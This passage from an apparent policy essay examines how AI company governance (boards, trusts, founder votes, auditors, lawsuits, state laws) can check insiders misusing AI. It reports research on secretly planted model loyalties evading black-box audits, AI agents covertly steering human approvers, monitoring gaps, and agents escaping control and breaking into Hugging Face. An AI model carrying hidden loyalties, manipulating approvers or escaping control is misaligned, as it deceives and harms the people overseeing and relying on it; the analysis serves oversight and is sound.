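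Finding hidden loyalties takes much more technical knowledge. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the training data, the training code and its change history, as well as the finished model. Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) supports this with experiments on small open models. Tests from outside mostly missed a planted loyalty, even when the testers knew whom it favoured, while inspecting the training data revealed it. Ideally, auditors would find the loyalty before the model helps build its successor. Directors are unlikely to find it themselves, but they can make sure auditors get this access.

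For exclusive access, the overseer needs to know who is using which model, with what safeguards and how much computing power. A complete log would record all of this, but someone might have to act on it within hours. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI involving a misbehaving AI agent. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

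That response did not require anyone to overrule a superior. If the chief executive had been running the model, the reviewer would have had to find a director willing to intervene. Trustees who act by replacing directors are too slow to stop misuse in progress. Anthropic's trust, for example, left a board seat empty for more than four months in 2026. Trustees can, however, choose directors who will respond faster.

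### Which checks work against which routes

The matrix below includes a founders' mutual veto, which stops any one founder from using their joint control alone. Anthropic's seven co-founders have a loose version, as do Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, while Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at SpaceX need nobody else's votes. The entries are inferences from each body's powers and access to information, because nobody has tested these checks against a real attempt at misuse.

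| Check | AI loyal to one leader | Hidden loyalty | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Good: can inspect the AI's instructions and, except at SpaceX, dismiss the chief executive | Poor without auditors | Good if it receives the access logs, otherwise poor |
| Trust or nonprofit | Fair: can replace directors who tolerate it, but slowly | Poor without auditors, though OpenAI's safety committee could halt a release if they found something | Poor: often too slow, and there may be no release to halt |
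| Founders' mutual veto | Fair: the other founders can withdraw their votes | Poor: the other founders may not know | Poor, especially if the founders share the access |
| Employees | Good while the company depends on them | Fair: people who train models may notice | Fair: colleagues may notice special privileges |
| Outside auditors | Fair: can test whom the AI obeys | Good with the training data and code, poor with only the finished model | Fair: can check the logs but may miss unlogged use |
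| Government | Fair: can set conditions for AI it buys | Fair: can buy from several suppliers | Fair: can require disclosure, but may learn too late |

The founders' veto looks weakest because it covers votes on shares and directors, not the use of models. A co-founder who discovers misuse could help remove the person responsible, but the veto does not give them access to the logs. Co-founders are also likely to be among the few people with privileged access.

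Governments have powers that company bodies lack, including criminal prosecution. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists prosecution as the consequence an insider would face for tampering with a model, and describes insiders as limited by their own access and expertise. That description fits an engineer with a grievance much better than a chief executive, who can order other people to grant access and supply expertise. Prosecution also comes after the misuse, and would do little to deter an insider who expected to control the prosecutors.

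The danger can also come from a government. Davidson told AXRP that if a president demanded AI without safeguards, companies might be in a weak position to refuse. A board willing to refuse would then be protecting the public from the state, so simply handing officials control of the company could remove a useful check.

Adding more checks helps less than it seems to if the same people can block them all. States sometimes divide military power to make a coup harder, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that the equivalent for computing systems is useful only if no single coalition can disable every way of recovering control. Suppose a company has three ways to alert its board:

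- the head of security reviews the access logs and reports problems to the general counsel
- an outside auditor sends its findings to the general counsel
- employees call a hotline that the general counsel's office runs

A chief executive who wins over the general counsel blocks all three channels, because they all run through the general counsel. If the auditor reported to the trustees instead, and the hotline went to a regulator, the chief executive would have to win over or deceive at least three separate parties, even though the number of channels would be the same.

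Real companies have a similar problem. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board they supervise. The founders and employees who can apparently overrule Anthropic's trust also have daily access to the company's models.

### Constitutional terms and operating rules

Constitutional terms, such as share classes, a trust's right to elect directors and a nonprofit's vetoes, determine who can appoint, overrule and remove the people in charge. Operating rules govern daily work, such as who may use an unreleased model and who reviews its training. Trustees who can replace most of the board may still not know about a model that the chief executive uses in private. Even a perfect access log is useless if the chief executive can switch it off and nobody can object.

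Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they recommend. The next table shows how this problem affects particular rules.

| Operating rule | How a hostile chief executive could defeat it | What would help it survive |
|---|---|---|
| Log who uses which model | Demand an exemption or switch logging off | A board committee that receives its own copy and must approve any exemption |
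| Require several people to approve sensitive work | Choose approvers who always agree | Approvers whom the chief executive cannot dismiss alone |
| Audit training data and code | Restrict the auditors' access or end their contract | A board committee, trust or regulator that hires the auditors |
| Publish rules for model behaviour | Rewrite them, or train a private model that ignores them | A board vote on changes, and audits that include internal models |
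| Provide a whistleblower channel | Send reports to loyal managers and punish the people who make them | A recipient outside management, and legal protection |
| Store copies of models with an outside body | Stop sending new ones | A contract or law that requires them |

All six need some kind of backer, but stored copies are unusual because those already outside the company remain safe whatever the chief executive does next. Davidson suggested on the podcast that companies could send each model to a secure site, where others could test it years later. A company can also compute a digital fingerprint of a model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. An inspector could compare fingerprints to confirm that the stored copy matches the one in use. A leader who plants a loyalty in a model would then risk exposure by any detection method that someone might invent later.

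Requiring approval from three executives may provide little more protection than requiring it from one if all three rely on the same AI system for advice. Better legal terms cannot fix this weakness. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Pistillo and colleagues propose slipping deliberately flawed proposals into the approval queue and measuring how often the human approvers reject them. A board could use the same test on the people who approve its chief executive's requests.

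Operating rules can still help without a strong backer. Davidson and colleagues expect many potential usurpers to be opportunists, who would act if an easy chance arose but would not spend years creating one. A chief executive with unlogged access to a powerful model already has such a chance, while one who must first ask the security team to disable logging has to explain why and may draw attention by asking. Rules that take little of researchers' time are also harder to abolish in the name of efficiency.

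The company's constitutional terms matter much more against a determined leader. At SpaceX, any internal rule that binds Musk lasts only as long as he tolerates it, unless a law or an outside contract requires it. Meta's directors could insist on logging Zuckerberg's use of a model, but he could replace them. If they learned of the dispute and wanted to act, OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust could support directors who insisted on such a rule.

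### What developers' own rules say

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models describes how they should behave. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, which directly addresses misuse by the company's leaders. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that it trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it. The constitution also mentions internal mechanisms meant to stop Anthropic's official channels from training or deploying Claude harmfully, but does not explain how they work.

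OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The versions from late 2025 rule out using its models to conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic processes. Each company writes its own rules and trains its models to follow them, so the rules restrain its leaders only if those leaders cannot quietly change the text or the training.

The companies also monitor how their staff and AI agents use models internally. Pistillo and colleagues found that OpenAI says its monitoring covers "most" deployment settings, while Anthropic's published figures cover only its most-used internal platform. These systems are designed mainly to detect AI that misbehaves, so they might not flag a model that faithfully carried out an executive's improper request.

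Chief executives, safety committees and other senior people still make major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as AI takes over more research, but had not said which ones when Pistillo and colleagues wrote in November 2026. Such a rule would keep AI from making those decisions, but would do little to stop insider misuse if the chief executive were the one giving approval.

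### What happens when AI replaces the staff

Employees are a strong check mainly because leaders need them. OpenAI's staff used that power to bring back a chief executive in November 2023, but they could also use it to oppose one. As Davidson said on the podcast, asking all of a company's employees to keep quiet about a coup would backfire.

Automation reduces the number of people who must know about a secret scheme. Suppose a scheme needs 50 employees, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If AI does most of the work and only five people need to know, that chance rises to about 77%. Real employees influence one another, and some matter more than others, but needing fewer of them would have a similar effect.

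Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude was already writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in November 2026. The share of research and development work that AI led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that AI did most of a task from a general request, while employees still supervised and approved the results.

But they see less of it. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at Anthropic at any one time. Its monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week, and people review about 50 of those. That means people read about one in every one to two million transcripts. An employee who might once have written a suspicious piece of code and wondered what it was for may now never see it.

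Staff also lose bargaining power when AI can take over their work, because a threat to resign is much less serious if the company can train its next model without them. Anthropic's special employee shares could also become a weaker check, because fewer employees would be left to vote and executives would have chosen which ones to keep.

AI systems could partly take over employees' role as a check on insider misuse. Davidson and colleagues suggest configuring them to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. But a chief executive who controls how the company trains its AI could remove that behaviour more easily than they could persuade hundreds of employees to stay silent.

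They therefore recommend that separate human teams keep control of different stages of development, even once AI can do all the work. Cutting these teams would look like an obvious saving to a company under pressure to move faster. A charter could protect them by requiring the trust or nonprofit to consent before management shrinks them below a set size.

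## What crises, courts and legislators have changed later

Outsiders such as courts, attorneys general and legislators can also try to constrain a company's leaders, even years after its founding. The table lists the main attempts to do this at AI companies since 2024, along with an older case involving the Hershey chocolate company.

| Outside force | Basis for acting | Result by December 2026 | Did it depend on a founding choice? |
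|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general, on OpenAI's restructuring | Supervision of charities | OpenAI kept nonprofit control and made 20 concessions | Yes, the choice to be a charity |
| Pennsylvania's attorney general, on Hershey | Supervision of charities | The sale of the company stopped | Yes, the founder's charitable trust |
| Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI | Donations to the charity | Dismissed as too late | Yes, the choice to be a charity |
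| California's suit against OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance law | Pending | No |
| Nonprofits' suit against five companies | Unfair competition law | Pending | No |
| State AI safety laws | Legislation | Duties to publish safety rules and report incidents, with audits to follow | No |
| Resignations | None needed | Publicity, but no known change in who controls a company | No |

### Why attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI

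State attorneys general enforce charity law because the people a charity is meant to help are usually too numerous or loosely defined to sue. California law gives its attorney general the main responsibility for protecting charitable assets in the state. Delaware's attorney general has similar authority over charities incorporated there, including OpenAI's nonprofit.

OpenAI's 2024 plan would have ended the charity's control of a very valuable business, so either attorney general could have asked a court to block it. They had leverage even without winning such a case, because investors had made their money conditional on a restructuring and a long delay could have been expensive. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described an investigation lasting a year and a half and "extensive negotiations".

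An attorney general has no charitable property to protect at a company with no charitable parent. Musk's xAI could therefore drop its public-benefit status, and Anthropic could give its founders a majority of the votes, without asking an attorney general for approval. An attorney general can still sue such a company for deceiving customers or endangering the public, but the laws against that conduct leave its owners to decide who runs it.

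### How Pennsylvania stopped the sale of Hershey

Milton Hershey, founder of the chocolate company, put his shares in a charitable trust that supported a school for orphans. By 2002 the trust held about 77% of the company's votes and depended on the company for more than half of its wealth. In July the trustees announced that they would look for a buyer for the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop them because a sale could hurt the town of Hershey. A judge temporarily banned a sale in early September. The trustees gave up two weeks later, although the chewing gum maker Wrigley had offered about $12.5 billion.

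The trust's terms did not forbid a sale, but Fisher, as attorney general, had a say because Milton Hershey had made the trust charitable more than 80 years earlier. Fisher acted within weeks, much faster than most lawsuits move.

It is less clear that Fisher protected the right people. Klick and Sitkoff's *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) found that Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the plan and fell to $65 after the trustees dropped it. They estimated the cost to the trust at roughly $850 million. That money would have benefited the school's children, but Fisher's main argument was about the local economy.

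An attorney general who represents "all of humanity", as Delaware's did with OpenAI, has even more freedom to choose which interests to defend. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's 2025 statement listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California alongside its promises on safety, though where the company is based matters little to most of humanity.

Because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a charity, no attorney general would have the grounds Fisher had to stop its trustees if they agreed to give up their board seats.

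### Why Musk lost his case against OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. Donors usually cannot sue over how a charity uses their gifts, because enforcement is the attorney general's responsibility. Musk argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would have required OpenAI to use them for a particular purpose. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had profited unfairly and should have to give up the gains. Besides damages, he asked for Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI's board and an end to its for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

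On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported that jurors found he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021, which put his suit outside a three-year limit. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

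The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed this in the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, and the verdict form supports him. Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported the judge's view that he may struggle on appeal because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact. Appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact.

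OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). A gift agreement signed at the start could have settled that point, but it would not necessarily have given him more time to sue.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a company changes in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 and 2025. A donor who waits to see whether the first step does any harm may miss the deadline. California's attorney general, Bonta, can wait longer because he has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. Musk had brought Bonta into his lawsuit, but Bonta asked the court to dismiss him in early 2025, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). The two attorneys general then got their concessions through separate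 negotiations.

### The lawsuits of November 2026

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* this time relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community, rather than on charity law. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

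California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, surrender any profits from the violations and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. With two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents and $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

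None of these demands would change who chooses OpenAI's directors. The Unfair Competition Law lets a court appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of property or a business, if necessary to stop an unlawful practice. But a court would be very unlikely to begin by appointing a receiver for a company that can obey an order.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Other companies' models have also broken into outside systems, so his objection has some merit, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI misled the public.

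Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same San Francisco court. The nonprofits want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

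Private groups can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association suing the insurer Aetna, provided that the costs were separate from those of the lawsuit itself. The nonprofits may therefore be allowed to sue, but they still have to persuade a judge that building frontier models is an unlawful or unfair business practice.

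During OpenAI's restructuring, Public Citizen could only urge the attorneys general to act. Now it is suing in its own name, under a law that also applies to Meta and SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg and Musk can outvote all other stockholders at those companies, but their votes cannot override a court ruling.

Florida is seeking something closer to a change in governance. It sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users and wants to hold Altman personally liable. In September it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If the judge agreed, an outsider would gain a role in decisions that OpenAI's charter leaves to the company and its foundation. The request was still pending in November. Eight more states sued OpenAI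 in October, asking courts to stop the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it added safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed, but OpenAI was already under pressure over the Hugging Face break-in. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI announced steps on 18 August to slow its training, then restarted its largest run ten days later.

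Lawsuits like these can take many years. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint for public nuisance in 2000, other California cities and counties joined, and the case settled in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, as in the Hershey case, but only if someone knows what to complain about. Hugging Face noticed that someone had attacked it, but if a chief executive secretly used a model to plan a political campaign, there might be no obvious victim to complain.

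### What state laws require whatever the charter says

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

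Some of SB 53's requirements strengthen oversight inside companies. Companies must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and may not punish them for using it. At least every three months, the company must pass these reports to its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Directors chosen by a founder therefore have a legal right to hear these warnings, which makes it harder for a chief executive to keep them uninformed.

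The law covers less insider misuse than it seems to. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, through specific routes such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping control. That definition would probably not cover a chief executive using a model to swing an election.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

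Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, and a chief executive cannot cancel them, though a company that picks its own auditor may look for a lenient one.

None of these duties determines who controls a company. Musk can comply with all three laws and still veto his own dismissal at SpaceX, and Anthropic's founders can comply and keep their majority. The laws mainly give directors, officials and the public more information, but the company's own rules still govern who can act on it.

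A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with the narrower document it published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The older framework calls for stopping further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability, and it covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. The newer document omits the commitment to stop development and applies mainly to models released outside the company. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 for breaking the newer, weaker document. The older framework remains in place, but OpenAI can change it more freely.

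### What resignations achieved in 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, described a surge of public attention to AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

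Little evidence suggests that these departures changed who controls either company. In the month Coxon resigned, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve the share class that gives its founders a majority. OpenAI's foundation appointed Paul Christiano the same month, but its October deadline for adding a nonprofit-only director explains the timing better than staff pressure does.

A few resignations over several weeks harm a company far less than a mass departure like the one OpenAI's staff threatened in November 2023, and the company can replace the people who go. Employees who leave also lose access to internal systems and the chance to refuse an improper request. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, nonetheless urged safety-minded staff to quit. If only the most worried people follow his advice, the remaining staff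 will probably be less likely to challenge their leaders.

Staff warnings can have more effect when someone with legal power uses them. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the danger of losing control of AI. Those statements could help Bonta persuade a judge that the risk is real and that the company knew about it.

Companies that respond to public concern by slowing down together can face antitrust claims. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, arguing that the companies' public agreement to slow their development illegally restricts competition. A company that slows down alone avoids that risk but may lose customers to its rivals.

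## When a rigid structure is itself the danger

Courts, regulators and departing employees have rarely changed who controls an AI company, so whoever holds control under its charter will probably keep it. That is reassuring if the holder is careful and honest, but a rule that protects a good founder from impatient investors also makes a bad founder hard for anyone to remove, and it may later protect whoever inherits the founder's shares.

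### Founder votes that never expire

Bebchuk and Kastiel argued against permanent founder control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), nine years before they criticised SpaceX. They accept that giving a founder extra votes may be worthwhile when a company lists, because the founder may understand the business best. Over time, though, the founder's skills may fade or stop suiting the market. A founder who sells stock but keeps the votes also bears less of the cost of bad decisions.

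One of Bebchuk and Kastiel's examples is the media company Viacom. By 2016 its controller, Sumner Redstone, was 93 and people were disputing his mental capacity in court. He still held about 80% of the votes while owning roughly a tenth of the equity, and the other stockholders could do nothing about it. They propose that unequal voting rights should end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless stockholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them.

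Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, argued against permanent founder control in a 2018 speech, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, comparing it to royalty. Later that year, the Council of Institutional Investors asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to make newly listed companies end unequal votes within seven years. Nasdaq has no such rule, and in 2026 it listed Anthropic, whose founders' votes end only after certain events. Large investors have opposed unequal votes for years, but Lichtenberg points out that the companies they most want to own are often the most eager to have unequal votes.

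### How founder control ages

*The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) compared American companies with one and two classes of shares between 1980 and 2019. Those with two classes had higher average valuations when they listed, but this premium tended to fade as they aged, possibly because the gap between insiders' votes and their financial stake widened. In an earlier version of the study, based on a matched sample from 1980 to 2015, the premium disappeared about six years after listing, according to Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business.

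That is close to the seven years the Council wanted, but the average combines two groups of companies with different results. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018), the researchers' own summary, reports that companies that listed at a discount stayed at a discount, so a compulsory time limit might help them. Companies that listed at a premium showed no sign of harm in at least their first decade. A seven-year limit would therefore end founder control at some companies where it was not yet costing investors anything.

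These studies measure how much founder control is worth to investors. They support reviewing that control after several years, but they don't measure its danger to anyone else, so they can't show when a founder becomes more likely to misuse AI.

### Why founders ask for protection

Defenders of unequal voting rights reply that some good projects look foolish for years. Investors can't easily tell these from bad ones, so a founder they could remove might abandon anything with a distant payoff. The benefits of caution in AI are also hard for investors to see. If a company holds back a model for six months of testing, they can count the lost sales but not the accidents that the testing prevented.

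Some evidence supports this view. Cremers and colleagues think the premium at listing may partly reflect founders' unusual vision and leadership. Ritter also found that technology companies with unequal voting rights beat the market in their first three years. But the average premium lasts well beyond three years, so these returns are compatible with founder control becoming costly later.

The defence also justifies less protection than founders often get. It is a reason to stop stockholders from dismissing a founder over a disappointing year, but not to stop directors from doing so when they discover serious wrongdoing. A charter could preserve the founder's votes on ordinary business while letting independent directors dismiss a chief executive if an outside investigator finds that the executive misused AI. At SpaceX, by contrast, the directors need Musk's consent to dismiss him.

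### When guardians go too far

People with no financial stake can also use a protected position badly. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how Unilever, when it bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, agreed to a board controlled by independent directors. These directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the ice-cream maker's social mission. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disagreements privately.

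In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. Lawsuits and counter-boycotts followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost more market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to permanently keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had hurt Unilever's investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

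Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, which ended with most of the directors gone and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers leaving to start possible competitors. They conclude that guardians who answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little. Two cases are limited evidence, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, Unilever could have learned little from twenty quiet years about how the directors would use their power in a serious conflict, and observers can learn similarly little about a trust that has never publicly opposed its company.

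### How a commitment fades while the text survives

A structure can also fail through drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies an idea from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who imagined a bidder offering to buy a socially responsible listed company and make it more profitable by running it less responsibly.

Suppose a stockholder would gain $10,000 by accepting a takeover bid, but would give up $50,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone. If there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that her shares decide the outcome, she may feel responsible for just $5 of that $50,000, so she sells. If the other stockholders reason the same way, the bid succeeds even though most of them dislike the result. Directors who want to avoid a takeover therefore behave worse themselves before any bidder appears.

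Founder votes, trusts and nonprofit control can all block such a bidder. But the chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people, and that the greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", employees and technology suppliers who own equity and also provide something the company can't do without. OpenAI's employees had seen its valuation rise from $29 billion to at least $80 billion in about a year. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company's work. Unlike ordinary stockholders, the staff and Microsoft together could destroy OpenAI.

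Directors may drift too. Stokel-Walker quotes the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill on the OpenAI directors who sit on both of its boards: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The chapter considers two remedies. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But someone would have to measure safety, and these awards typically cover three years, while some dangers could take much longer to appear. A company could also pay people in cash raised by selling unusual debt. The company would not have to repay one kind if it met its social goals. Another kind would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting the existing owners. Both would make it expensive to drift from the mission, but few investors would buy enough of this debt to fund a frontier AI company.

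The chapter calls its account of OpenAI speculative, and later events weaken its suggestion that drift may be inevitable. When the chapter appeared in March 2025, OpenAI still planned to end nonprofit control. Two months later the company dropped that plan under pressure from two attorneys general, who held no equity and supplied nothing OpenAI needed. The theory also explains a rushed product launch better than insider misuse. Employees with valuable shares may want faster releases, but they also have reason to fear a chief executive whose secret scheme could ruin the company.

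### Tallarita on the limits of company governance

The law professor Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply amoral drift to AI companies, within weeks of Altman's return. His *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) draws five lessons and a warning from the crisis. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes him as saying that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives".

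By that standard, Anthropic's listing was only half successful, because it limited investors' power but increased that of the founders, several of whom run the company. KSL also reports that Anthropic used its exemption as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominating and governance committee. The trust still chooses most of the directors, so the constraint on executives depends heavily on the trustees.

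Tallarita doubts that even inventive structures can contain the profit motive at companies that need so much investment. In a passage quoted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, he compares AI safety to nuclear proliferation and biological hazards, where the law relies on extraordinary controls. He expects company governance to help during a transition, until governments take on the main role. Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two companies would achieve little, because rivals would rush to take the profitable work those companies refused.

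This argument is strongest for dangers that come from competition. But if a board stops its own chief executive from rigging an election, a rival company cannot do it in the executive's place, so a single well-governed company can still reduce that risk. Governments may also want to misuse AI themselves. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, suggest a compromise in which the law would require AI start-ups to have a board committee on security and safety. A founder could not abolish the committee, but a founder who chose the directors could still fill it with friends.

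Gadinis (2026), in slides for a law class, observes that structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's entrench the discretion of people committed to a mission without dictating how they use it. A good design therefore has to allow for the possibility that those people may change, or be replaced by others who care less about the mission.

### A founder who turns to misuse after ten years

Suppose a founder is chief executive of an AI company and starts with 55% of the votes. The founder runs it responsibly for ten years, then begins secretly using an unreleased model to help a political ally win an election. A director finds out. Without special safeguards, the founder can replace any director who objects.

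The table compares five designs on this case and on the opposite one, in which the founder stays careful but investors demand a reckless release. Under the time limit and the event-based sunset, the founder chooses the whole board until the extra votes end. Under the next two designs, the trust or the outside appointers choose most of the directors.

| Design | Founder turns to misuse | Investors demand a reckless release |
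|---|---|---|
| Extra votes end after seven years | Directors can dismiss the founder, if stockholders will support them | The founder may be unable to resist |
| Extra votes end on death, departure or a large sale of stock | The founder keeps control | The founder can resist |
| Trustees choose their own successors | The trust's directors can act, if the trustees are still independent | The trust's directors can resist, on the same condition |
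| Outside bodies take turns to appoint directors | The directors can act unless the founder has won over most of them | The directors can resist, but may know less about the company |
| Safeguards are easy to add and hard to remove | Access logs survive, but someone else must act on them | Investors can't quickly abolish safety tests |

**A time limit** works in this example only because the founder waited. If the change of heart were equally likely in any of the first twenty years, the founder would still have the extra votes in 35% of cases under a seven-year limit and 75% under a fifteen-year one. A founder who knows when the extra votes expire also has a reason to act before then. Bebchuk and Kastiel's renewal vote would not solve this, because stockholders unaware of the scheme would probably reward ten good years with an extension.

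An event-based sunset is better at stopping heirs from inheriting control than at stopping the founder. Drafters could add a finding of misuse as a trigger. A criminal conviction might take years, but an outside investigator could act faster if the founder did not control the appointment or the budget. Drafters also need to decide what replaces the founder's votes. The staggered board Anthropic has chosen would slow the removal of whichever directors were in office, good or bad.

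**A self-renewing trust** depends on a long series of appointments. Suppose all five original trustees have left by year ten, and each replacement had a 30% chance of deferring to the founder. The chance that at least three of the five defer is about 16%. If the founder's influence over appointments raises the 30% to 50%, the chance of a deferential majority rises to 50% too. That majority can then choose more people like itself. The courts are also unlikely to help. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allow unsafe but profitable work.

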